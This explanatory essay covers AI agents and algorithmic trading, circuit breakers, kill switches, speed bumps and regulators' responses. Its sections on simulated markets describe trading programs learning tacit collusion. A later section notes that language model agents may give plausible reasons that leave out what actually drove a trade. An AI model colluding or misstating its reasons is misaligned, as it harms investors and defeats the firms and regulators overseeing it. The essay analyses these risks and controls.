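Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. Thirty percent of respondents used AI agents and another 25 percent were testing them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. The uses included some "trading-related activities", which could mean anything from preparing a research note to sending an order.

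Learning systems can influence trades without placing them. Hall's understanding in 2024 was that firms were using neural networks to find trading signals, then building those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. A firm can then read the final rule but may not know why the signal works. Even where people make the final decision, they can still end up making the same trades if they all approve the same model's advice.

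In an April 2026 response to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England's deputy governor wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank is now running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to study when trading agents herd. This work also considers market-wide controls, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

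### From simulated markets to real ones

The simulations prove that collusion doesn't require communication or intent, but they are much weaker evidence that it happens in real markets or would last there.

Collusion is harder to sustain when more programs take part. With two programs, two rounds of punishment deterred a large order. With ten programs sharing the same cartel profit, a program gains about €10,100 by breaking the collusion and loses about €3,300 in each later round, so punishment has to last four rounds. If ten programs did collude, the damage would be greater, because the price would move half of the way to the true value instead of the 91 percent it moves under competition.

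Outsiders also limit collusion. If a pension fund's analysts work out the true value while the two programs hold back, the fund's best order is another 25,000 shares. The price then moves three-quarters of the way to the true value, as far as it would with three competing traders. Collusion is therefore most plausible where few traders have the information, as in a small company's shares or among a handful of very fast firms. It also becomes easier if automated trading has already driven the analysts out.

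Learning takes time as well. Suppose a Q-learning program distinguishes 500 situations and 20 order sizes, and has to try each combination 100 times, for a total of a million rounds. A program that makes one decision a second would finish in about two months of trading days, while one that makes one decision a day would need 4,000 years. So learned collusion is far more likely among market makers who compete every second than among funds that value companies, unless the funds train their programs in simulated markets. Programs that two firms train separately may not learn each other's signals, though, and a real market changes while a program is learning. Language model agents need far fewer trials, so the time needed to learn may not prevent them from colluding.

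The second route, shared caution, is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require monitoring or punishment. It needs only noisy results and programs with a similar bias, and real markets are very noisy. But a firm that noticed its program was trading too little could correct the bias and take profits from its rivals. A regulator could check whether firms do this by testing their programs together, as Hall recommends.

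### What a stated reason is worth

A language model agent can give a reason for every trade, but it generates the reason in the same way as the order, and a plausible reason may leave out what actually led to the decision. Hall similarly argues that a simplified summary that researchers use to interpret a neural network can also fit other networks that behave differently in some cases.

A firm that owns a trading agent can test the reason the agent gives for a trade. Suppose the agent sells a manufacturer's shares and cites a fall in new orders. The firm can run the same request 100 times but change the fall in orders to a rise. If the agent still sells 95 times, the fall in orders was not the real reason. If it sells only ten times, the explanation has passed one test. Nobody can test a human trader this way, because a person's memory can't be reset. The test requires the firm to have kept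 every input and to have access to the same version of the model, which a supplier may have replaced.

Many firms would struggle to do this. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that British firms rate as most important, and only 24 percent of firms claim to understand such systems in depth, according to 凤凰网. Most rely on the suppliers' assurances. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI developers have difficulty making their models explainable and replicable (CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

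Even an accurate reason for an order may not explain the price. Hall notes that a trader like Val would say a share rose because it had been cheap, while one like Flo would say it rose because there were more buyers than sellers. If most agents trade like Flo, their logs could truthfully record that each of them bought because it expected the others to buy. Their owners could then explain every trade without learning anything about what the company is worth.

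## Can people stop a market that moves faster than they do?

A firm can switch off a trading program without knowing why it trades. It is harder to do so in time, because a program can send thousands of orders while a person is still working out what has gone wrong. Firms, exchanges and regulators therefore decide in advance which conditions should halt trading, and computers carry out most of those decisions.

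### Four layers of control

| Control | What triggers it | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order outside a preset price, size or rate | That order |
| Kill switch | Usually a person at the firm, its broker or the exchange | All orders from one program or firm |
| Single-stock price band | A share price too far from its recent average | Trading in one share, for at least five minutes |
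| Market-wide halt | A large fall in a share index | Trading in all shares, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires American brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or have an implausible price or size. According to ESMA's February 2026 briefing, firms that use trading algorithms in the European Union must limit an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a program sends, and how often a strategy may repeat itself without human approval. These limits also apply to market makers' quotes.

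ESMA separates hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which only warn. It also expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to the small orders cut from it. Suppose the pension fund's trader types 5,000,000 shares instead of 500,000. Each 200-share order is worth about €8,000 and looks harmless, so only a limit on the whole order, now worth €200 million, would catch the mistake.

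A similar mistake caused the Nordic flash crash of May 2022, which led to the review behind the briefing. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up list of 711 warnings without having to scroll through it, and an execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. British regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million and criticised the lack of a hard block on the whole order.

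A kill switch cancels a program's or a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. EU rules require firms to have one. ESMA expects both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor each program in real time. The head of the trader's own desk doesn't count as independent. ESMA also expects written procedures for what to do after an alarm.

Price bands and market-wide halts are circuit breakers, rules that limit prices or halt trading at a preset threshold. For a large American company's shares, the band is normally 5 percent above and below the average price over the past five minutes. If our manufacturer were that large and its shares averaged $40, nobody could trade them below $38 or above $42. If the best offer fell to $38 and stayed there for 15 seconds, trading would pause on every American exchange for at least five minutes and restart with an auction. Most smaller companies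 have bands of 10 percent, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of May 2010, but a share that falls steadily by 1 percent a minute can stay inside them because the average falls too.

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. If it closed at 7,000, the thresholds are:

- 7 percent, or 6,510, which stops trading for 15 minutes
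- 13 percent, or 6,090, which stops it for another 15 minutes
- 20 percent, or 5,600, which ends trading for the day

Suppose the index falls to 6,510 at 11:20 a.m. Trading stops until 11:35, and a second fall to 6,510 that day does not halt it again. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent threshold applies. EU law requires each exchange to be able to halt trading after a sharp price move, but each sets its own thresholds, and no index-based halt covers the whole Union.

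### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to find the switch

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in American shares, took about 45 minutes to stop a program that was losing money. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges. On the eighth, the signal meant for the new software activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function split orders into smaller ones, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that counted the shares already traded. As a result, the function kept sending orders after it had filled the originals.

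The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error involving the old function, but nobody had set these up as alarms. While searching for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too.

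Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no automatic control enforced it, and the account ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If the limit had been enforced, it would have stopped the program in about a second, assuming the positions grew at their average rate. ESMA now expects firms to prevent this kind of loop by comparing the running total of small orders with the original order.

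People who can stop a program are a poor substitute for a limit that stops it automatically. Even a perfect kill switch would have left Knight holding whatever the program had already bought, since cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades.

### August 2015: halts that hid prices

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped by about 5 percent, too little for a market-wide halt. But American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and exchange-traded funds 1,278 times that day. The pauses affected 471 securities, most of them funds, according to a note by SEC staff.

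Market makers keep an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other, so they need current prices for the shares it holds. If 15 percent of a fund's holdings have stopped trading and could have fallen by anything from 5 to 20 percent, the fund's value is uncertain by 2.25 percent (15 percent of a 15-point range). A market maker who usually earns a few hundredths of a percent on a trade will then quote a much wider spread or stop quoting.

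Many market makers did so. One of the largest funds that track the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26 percent, five times as far as the index. Further pauses then interrupted its recovery, because the price bands were calculated from a price that was far too low and also blocked the return to a sensible one. Investors whose stop-loss orders sold the fund near the bottom lost about a quarter of their money, although the shares it held had fallen far less.

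Each pause followed its rule, and many protected people who wanted to trade the paused share. But together the pauses removed information that traders needed to price other assets. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause, for example by letting the auction price move further if buyers and sellers remain out of balance.

### A breaker that lasted four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January, it fell 5 percent within 13 minutes of the opening and was down 7 percent about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

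The regulator accepted that the circuit breaker had produced a magnet effect, in which investors sell faster as a halt approaches because they want to get out before trading stops. Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The yuan was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that this can happen even if nobody panics. Their investors disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. A simplified version uses a standard rule for how much of their wealth such investors put into shares:

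fraction of wealth in shares = expected return above cash / variance of the return

Suppose an index stands at 100. Optimists expect it to reach 106 in a year and pessimists expect 102. Cash earns nothing, and the return has a standard deviation of 20 percent, so its variance is 0.04. Optimists want shares worth 1.5 times their wealth (0.06 / 0.04), and pessimists want shares worth 0.5 times theirs (0.02 / 0.04). If the two groups are equally rich, they own all the shares between them.

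During a halt, nobody can reduce a position. An investor with debts could lose everything before trading resumes, so the optimists sell shares to repay their loans before the halt begins. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and will put all their wealth into shares only if they expect a return of 4 percent. The index therefore has to fall to 102 / 1.04, or about 98.1, without any news about the companies.

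The price includes more of this discount as a halt becomes more likely. If bad news raises the chance of a halt from 10 to 60 percent, the index falls roughly 1 percent more than the news itself justifies, which brings it closer to the threshold. The full model predicts that volatility and trading both rise near the threshold, and Chen and co-authors report market data that support this. In the model, a circuit breaker makes investors worse off if they trade mainly to share risk, but it can make them better off if much of the trading is misguided speculation.

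On 27 October 1997, the United States had an experience like China's. The thresholds were still fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index, and a fall of 350 points, about 4.5 percent, stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in less than 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day.

### Do buyers come back?

The current American circuit breaker had its first real test in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500's fall reached the 7 percent threshold on four days.

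| Day in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13 percent threshold. But on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had halted. On the other day, 18 March, it fell almost 10 percent below the previous close before recovering about half of the loss. The halts did not end the selling, and there was no reason to expect them to, since bad news about the pandemic was arriving every day.

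A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended, and found little sign of a magnet effect. The lack of signs is weak evidence against the effect, because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time for it to build up. Nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those four days without the halts.

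Pauses in single stocks are far more common, so researchers can compare them with similar moments when trading continued. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) made this comparison using Nasdaq order-book data. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and improved price discovery, but that volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. This suggests that buyers return but want a better price for the risk. The recovery after the five-second pause of May 2010 also fits the view that a short interruption can help when too few orders are waiting.

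The evidence for the magnet effect is strongest where the next threshold was close and would end trading for the day. When Chinese markets reopened at −5 percent, investors were 2 percentage points from being unable to sell until the next morning. American investors who reopen at −7 percent are 6 points from another 15-minute pause and 13 points from an early close, so they have much less reason to rush to sell. Borrowing makes the effect worse, because investors with debts have more to fear from being unable to sell. Regulators can change the distance between thresholds quickly, but they have much less control over how much investors have borrowed.

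### A kill switch for AI traders

All of these controls assume that a person is responsible for each program, even if nobody approves its individual orders. Some proposals for AI agents go further and require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each action before it takes effect. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on this for everything agents do. For example, if the pension fund's trader spent 20 seconds approving each of the 2,500 small trades in its purchase, she would need almost 14 hours to approve a single order.

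Breeden said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that better ways of holding people accountable for them may be needed. She also suggested that the Bank's simulations of trading agents could examine whether markets are already resilient enough, whether developers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and whether authorities might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She did not say who would operate such a switch or what would trigger it.

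According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank of England committee responsible for the stability of the British financial system had asked for more work on AI agents in markets and payments. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" should come before regulation. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, presented this as a call for a kill switch. Bailey's concern seems broader than trading, since he also stressed testing AI to reduce cyber threats.

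The FCA told MPs in October that it wanted to use its existing powers fully before asking for new ones over AI, Legal 500 reports. It also confirmed that firms will have to report significant AI failures and near-misses under its rules on major incidents. Near-misses could be especially useful for setting thresholds, because they show which limits nearly failed without a crash having to happen first.

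By November, the committee wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. Of the British financial firms that completed the October survey, 46 percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. The Bank of England said in its November stability report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups. In public, then, the market-wide switch had moved little beyond Breeden's suggestion.

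Such a switch would first have to identify which orders to stop. European firms already label orders that algorithms generate, but the label doesn't necessarily show whether AI chose the trade. A switch that blocked only AI agents' orders would miss conventional algorithms that trade on signals from AI, which ESMA notes often happens without a person in between. A switch that blocked every algorithm would stop almost all professional trading, so it would amount to a market-wide halt.

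Switching off only the AI agents could also remove buyers while everyone else keeps trading, whereas a general halt stops all buying and selling. Suppose AI agents account for 60 percent of the bids in a falling market and 40 percent of the sales. Blocking them would reduce buying more than selling, and the price would fall faster. Something similar happened in May 2010, when many firms stopped trading at the same time because they had hit their own safety limits. When a fault affects many traders, it is therefore safer to halt the whole market first, then switch off the faulty programs before trading resumes.

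ESMA favours controls inside each firm. It asks firms to consider the full range of signals an AI system might produce when setting pre-trade limits. It also asks them to watch for small recalibrations that together amount to an untested program. These precautions are sensible, but the review behind the briefing found that firms' practices varied and were not always robust. Limits within each firm also do not control the combined effect of all the agents.

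### Markets with no common closing bell

A halt works best when every place that trades the same thing stops together. In the United States, a pause in one share applies on all stock exchanges, and a market-wide halt also stops trading in S&P 500 futures in Chicago. In Europe, a share can pause on one exchange and continue trading on another. Orders may then move to the exchange that stayed open, where fewer buyers are waiting.

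No authority can halt trading worldwide. If New York halts trading at 9:35 a.m., it is afternoon in Frankfurt, and investors there can still sell a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The fund's market makers then can't see current prices for its holdings, which was also the problem in August 2015. Regulators could agree to halt related products together, but they would have to decide in advance whose threshold triggers the halt and who may restart trading.

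The American thresholds measure a fall from the previous close, so a market that never closes needs another starting point, such as the price 24 hours earlier or a moving average. American exchanges have been preparing to trade shares for most of the night on weekdays, but the present bands and halts were designed for the session from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. S&P 500 futures have an overnight price limit of 7 percent in either direction. Trading can continue within the limit but not beyond it, so this control does not depend on anyone being awake.

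Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock and have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, falling prices led exchanges to automatically close about $19 billion of customers' leveraged positions within a day. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token meant to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance later compensated some customers. Forced selling could still have happened with a halt, but customers would have had time to add money to their accounts first.

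### Who uses the pause

People control fast markets mainly by deciding in advance what will trigger a pause in trading. Computers apply the trigger, and people use the pause to respond. During a 15-minute halt, a fund manager can read the news, ask a lender for more time and place an order for the reopening auction. In a five-second pause, only programs can do much, although an order that a person placed earlier may still be there when trading resumes.

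This lets people limit damage, but only from events that somebody has anticipated. Knight's staff had no automatic limit for a program that failed to track what it had bought, and the designers of China's breaker set its second threshold too close to the first. People can correct such mistakes afterwards, as American regulators and exchanges did after 1997, 2010 and 2015, but by then some investors have already sold at the wrong price.

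The pause is also less useful if few people are left to act during it. If funds let AI agents make their investment decisions, the agents may resume trading after 15 minutes with the same instructions and the same signal to sell. Someone would have to change those instructions or switch the agents off before trading restarts. To do that, firms will need to know which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do, according to the November assessment reported by Business Quarter.

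## Can rules slow machine trading without making prices worse?

Besides halting trading in emergencies, some exchanges slow it on ordinary days, usually by a few milliseconds or less. Some economists want to replace continuous trading. The main target is latency arbitrage, in which a firm profits from public information because it reacts slightly sooner than anyone else.

### Racing for an old price

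Suppose a market maker in New York offers 10,000 units of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 at $400.02 each. In Chicago, S&P 500 futures jump, and each unit is now worth $400.10. The market maker and nine other fast firms receive the new futures price at the same moment. The market maker sends a cancellation, and the other firms send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it loses 8 cents a unit, or $800.

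The ten firms all have the same information. To cover its losses from their race, the market maker has to quote a wider spread or offer fewer units, so the cost falls on investors who trade the fund.

The firms would save money if they all stopped buying faster equipment, but none can afford to stop alone. Suppose ten equally fast firms share $100 million a year in profits from races. A faster connection costs $4 million a year and beats every firm without one. One firm's yearly profit then depends on what the others do:

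| | The other nine keep the old connection | The other nine buy the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps the old connection | $10 million | $0 |
| This firm buys the faster one | $96 million | $6 million |

Buying pays in both columns, so all ten firms buy. Each then earns $4 million less than before, and none is ahead.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes a race to send trading information faster between Chicago and New York. In 2010, a company completed a nearly straight cable between them at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The paper found that in 2011, S&P 500 futures and the largest S&P 500 fund moved almost perfectly together over a day, an hour or even a minute, but their typical correlation was only 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and 0.007 over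 one millisecond.

They counted about a thousand opportunities a day to trade on these gaps, worth roughly $75 million a year, or about $300 each. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. Faster machines therefore made the two prices agree 90 milliseconds sooner, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a factory. Profits from reacting to official statistics did not grow with speed either. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) estimates them at roughly $19,000 per announcement for the fund and $50,000 for the futures.

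### Two billion messages from London

Order-book data show who won a race but not who lost, because an order that arrives too late never changes the book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages between traders and the exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed orders and cancellations. The data cover the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

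Each of the 100 largest shares had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next message by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares, or 44 percent if the researchers allowed up to three milliseconds between messages. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. In races, they did about 80 percent of the trading against waiting orders but had posted only 42 percent of the orders taken, so much of the money went from slower traders to these firms.

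The average race was worth only about £2. Total race profits equaled 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races. On the pension fund's €20 million purchase, that would be about €1,060, or a fifth of a cent per share. Traders in London paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending latency arbitrage would make trading about 17 percent cheaper, assuming that competing market makers passed on all their savings. Their worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion) is less certain because it assumes that other stock markets resemble London's.

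By these figures, latency arbitrage costs a household little but large funds a considerable amount. The savings from any remedy have to outweigh its drawbacks, such as less dependable offers.

### The 350-microsecond delay at IEX

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange deliberately applies to some or all orders. If it delays every message equally, it can't change who wins a race on that exchange, because the market maker's cancellation and the orders to buy still arrive in the same sequence.

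The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, but incoming prices from other exchanges skip the delay, according to the Federal Register (2020). So do updates to pegged orders, whose prices IEX adjusts automatically as the market moves. Suppose a fund has a pegged order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, now $40.01, and prices on other exchanges drop by 4 cents. A fast firm tries to sell to the fund at $40.01. While the firm's order waits, IEX lowers the fund's bid to $39.97, so the fund avoids buying at the outdated price without needing a fast computer of its own. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, therefore call the delay asymmetric in practice, although people often describe it as equal for everyone. Ordinary limit orders on IEX don't get this protection.

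The evidence on IEX is mostly favourable. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, studied shares as they moved to IEX's new exchange in 2016 in alphabetical order, which has little to do with how they trade. Trading costs fell on average. Markets Media reports that Hu also found that news about the whole market got into individual share prices faster. Two other studies found improvements across the market, but one of them, Zhu (2022), found that a similar delay at NYSE American made little difference.

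IEX handles only about 2 percent of American share trading, so effects on the whole market are surprising. If IEX made its own trades a fifth cheaper, the average cost of trading across the market would fall by only 0.4 percent. Larger effects would have to come from competition with other exchanges or from something other than the delay. IEX had already delayed orders as a private trading venue, so Hu's comparison also includes the effect of becoming an exchange.

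### Who gets the head start at TSX Alpha

In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay most incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds. It exempted limit orders that wait in the book, if they were large enough. Suppose a broker wants 1,000 shares, sees 500 on offer on Alpha and 500 on another exchange, and sends an order to each at the same time. The other exchange fills its order immediately. A fast market maker with an offer on Alpha can see that trade and cancel its offer before the broker's Alpha order gets through the delay. The broker might try to send the Alpha order earlier, but it can't know exactly how much earlier because the delay is random.

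In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) concluded that fast market makers on Alpha gained at the expense of other market makers and the market as a whole. A 2016 draft by Chen and colleagues found that traders who needed to buy or sell immediately paid more across the whole market. One reply, reported in Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics*, was that nobody has to trade on Alpha, but that is a weak defence if costs rise elsewhere too.

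But Anderson and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Aramian and Comerton-Forde, found slightly lower trading costs and more shares on offer across the market. Neither result isolates the effect of the delay, because Alpha changed its fees and introduced the minimum order size at the same time. Alpha has since replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay, according to TSX (2023), which should make it easier for brokers to time their orders.

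In the United States, an exchange's best displayed quotes are generally protected, meaning that others may not trade past them at a worse price. In 2016, the SEC accepted deliberate delays if they were negligible, and its staff set the limit at one millisecond. The SEC did not approve the Chicago Stock Exchange's later proposal to delay only orders that take liquidity. Greenwich Associates, a consultancy, believes the main reason was that the exchange's quotes would have been protected while favouring one group of traders.

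An exchange could instead delay everything except cancellations. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* explains that market makers could then withdraw old quotes before fast firms could trade on them. Baldauf and Mollner's model of this design predicts more research on companies, because fast firms can no longer race ahead of an informed investor's remaining orders. However, a market maker may also withdraw an offer before the investor's order arrives, as happened to the broker on Alpha.

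### Does trading move to other exchanges?

If one exchange adds a delay, fast firms can race on another. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, this widens spreads on the exchange without a delay, and the slower exchange attracts investors who care less about speed.

The German derivatives exchange Eurex tested this in 2019, when it added a delay of one or three milliseconds to orders that took offers in some share options. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe a study by the French markets regulator, which found that spreads narrowed and more options were on offer at Eurex. The same happened at its competitor Euronext, which had no delay, and volume did not change significantly at either exchange. The regulator said it was not yet clear whether the improvement at Euronext would last. For options that traded only on Eurex, quoted spreads narrowed, but the spreads traders actually paid did not change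 significantly.

Aquis, a European exchange, went further in 2016 and banned firms that trade with their own money from taking offers. Spreads there fell by 11 percent, and the study found no harm to other exchanges.

So the fear that a delay simply moves the damage elsewhere has less support than the model implies. Exchanges still have a reason to avoid delays, because fast firms pay them fees on a large volume of trades and also buy quick data feeds and space for their servers. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) reports that all 13 American stock exchanges used continuous order books in early 2019.

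### Taiwan's switch away from batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead, which would collect orders for, for example, one second and fill them at a single price. A firm that is one millisecond faster then has an advantage only if news arrives in the last millisecond before the auction, so speed is worth about a thousandth as much. If a market maker's old offer at $400.02 remains, all the fast firms can bid for it. Their bids push the price towards the fair value of $400.10, so the market maker loses little on the sale.

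The researchers also expected auctions to leave a clearer record for regulators, since everyone would know what happened in each one. A clearer record would help people work out how a price came about, but the researchers did not test this expectation.

Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, when it replaced the auctions it had run every five seconds since 2014 with continuous trading. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found that market makers lost considerably more to traders who were faster or better informed, though lower costs of other kinds partly offset these losses. An earlier draft reported higher overall trading costs and fewer shares on offer.

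Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reported narrower spreads, steadier prices and better price discovery after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a large high-speed market maker, so it has an interest in continuous trading. The timing also makes any estimate doubtful, because a sell-off in the month of the switch had wiped out $340 billion of market value in Taiwan in two weeks, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

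Both studies found that trading volume rose. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, but Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage was the likely cause, which is plausible given how much of London's volume came from races. Taiwan's case doesn't settle whether auctions make trading cheaper, and its five-second interval was much longer than the one second or less that Budish and colleagues had in mind. Continuous trading certainly lets news enter the price a few seconds earlier.

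### China restricts programs directly

China restricts program trading. In February 2024, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred a quantitative fund manager, Lingjun, from trading for three days after it sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares in the first minute of a session. In May 2024, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that took effect that October and require investors to report their trading programs before using them.

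Since July 2025, the exchanges have classed an account as high-frequency if its orders and cancellations total at least 300 in a second or 20,000 in a day. Such accounts have to report more and face closer monitoring, and the exchanges may charge them higher fees. The pension fund's program, with 2,500 trades in two days, would be far below the threshold. A program that places and cancels an order every second would exceed it, with 28,800 orders and cancellations over China's four-hour session.

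The CSRC wants to go further. Its chairman, Wu Qing, promised in March 2026 to tighten the rules on high-frequency quantitative trading, as Xinhua's *China to deepen, refine regulation on high-frequency quantitative trading* (2026) reported. In June he said the regulator would prevent "the abuse of technological advantages" and crack down on manipulation, according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions* (2026). 财联社's *证监会主席吴清：持续完善程序化交易监管的机制安排* (2026) reported that he acknowledged in the same speech that foreign investors, mutual funds and some individuals also use trading programs.

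The rules have probably changed how firms trade. The CSRC counted about 1,600 high-frequency accounts at the end of June 2024, over 20 percent fewer than at the start of that year. But the count does not measure spreads or price discovery. The rules also took effect for the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group like the one in the American tick size pilot. They took effect two weeks after a stimulus package had set off a steep rise in share prices.

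Unlike a uniform delay, direct control also risks making prices reflect bad news more slowly than good news. This will happen if officials treat heavy selling as disorderly more readily than heavy buying. The Lingjun penalty isn't enough to tell whether they do, but it could make other funds hesitate to sell quickly after bad news.

### Which machines win, and what people gain

The delays and Taiwan's five-second auctions give people little time to react, so these rules mainly shift profits from machines that take outdated offers to machines that post offers. Investors gain if competition then narrows the spread, as it seems to have done on Eurex and Aquis.

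A delay can also reduce spending on speed, depending on its design. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican (2019) note that the evidence from real exchanges is mixed. Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that participants in Khapko and Zoican's experiment invested 20 percent less in speed when market makers could cancel orders without delay, but as much as before when everyone faced the same delay.

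People would have more influence over prices if slower trading made it profitable again to study companies. The tick size pilot suggests this can happen when fast trading declines. But the market studies of speed bumps that Aramian and Comerton-Forde review mainly measured spreads, the number of shares on offer and trading volume. To find out whether a delay brings analysts back, researchers would have to repeat Hu's comparison using the price jump ratio, and see whether a company's share price reflected more of its earnings before they were announced once the shares traded behind the delay.

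## Do companies and central banks still learn from prices and influence them?

Research on a company can help people outside the fund that pays for it. Suppose the manufacturer, which has 100 million shares, announces that it will buy a competitor, and its shares fall from €40 to €37 the same day. Investors have cut its value by €300 million. The managers spent months on the plan, but they may now suspect that it is a mistake and cancel it.

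*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews research on this feedback from prices to decisions. Managers usually know their own company better than any trader does, but a takeover also depends on the competitor's prospects and the state of the economy, which many investors together may know more about. One study it cites, Luo (2005), found that companies were more likely to complete a merger if their shares had done well when they announced it, even after controlling for information that managers and investors shared.

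In a 2019 survey by China's securities regulator and Tsinghua University, more than 90 percent of listed companies said they closely follow the stock market, both to guide investment and to raise money, according to VoxChina's *The Real Effects of the Chinese Stock Market*. But the companies may have said what they thought their regulator wanted to hear, and they could follow prices without acting on them.

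Managers can also misread prices. If the manufacturer's shares fell to €37 because funds in a crowded trade had to sell that day, the managers might cancel a good takeover in response to an unrelated fall.

### Accurate prices that managers can't use

Bond and colleagues distinguish between how well a price forecasts a company's value and how much it reveals of what decision-makers need to know. Dow and Gorton showed in a 1997 model that the two can differ completely.

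Suppose the manufacturer could build a factory for €100 million. The factory will be worth €180 million if demand for electric vans grows and nothing if it doesn't, and the managers think both are equally likely. Building would lose €10 million on average, so they don't build. If no investor studies demand either, the share price correctly includes nothing for the factory and is a perfect forecast. But if investors research demand and their trading reveals whether it will grow, the managers can build only when it will, which is worth €40 million on average.

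A price that only reflects public information, however quickly, helps managers just as little. When the manufacturer publishes its profits, programs may adjust the share price within milliseconds, but the managers already knew the figures. News about the wider economy may be new to them, but they can read it themselves. They can learn from the price only if other people have found out something they don't know, or have understood the public facts better.

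### How strongly investment follows the share price

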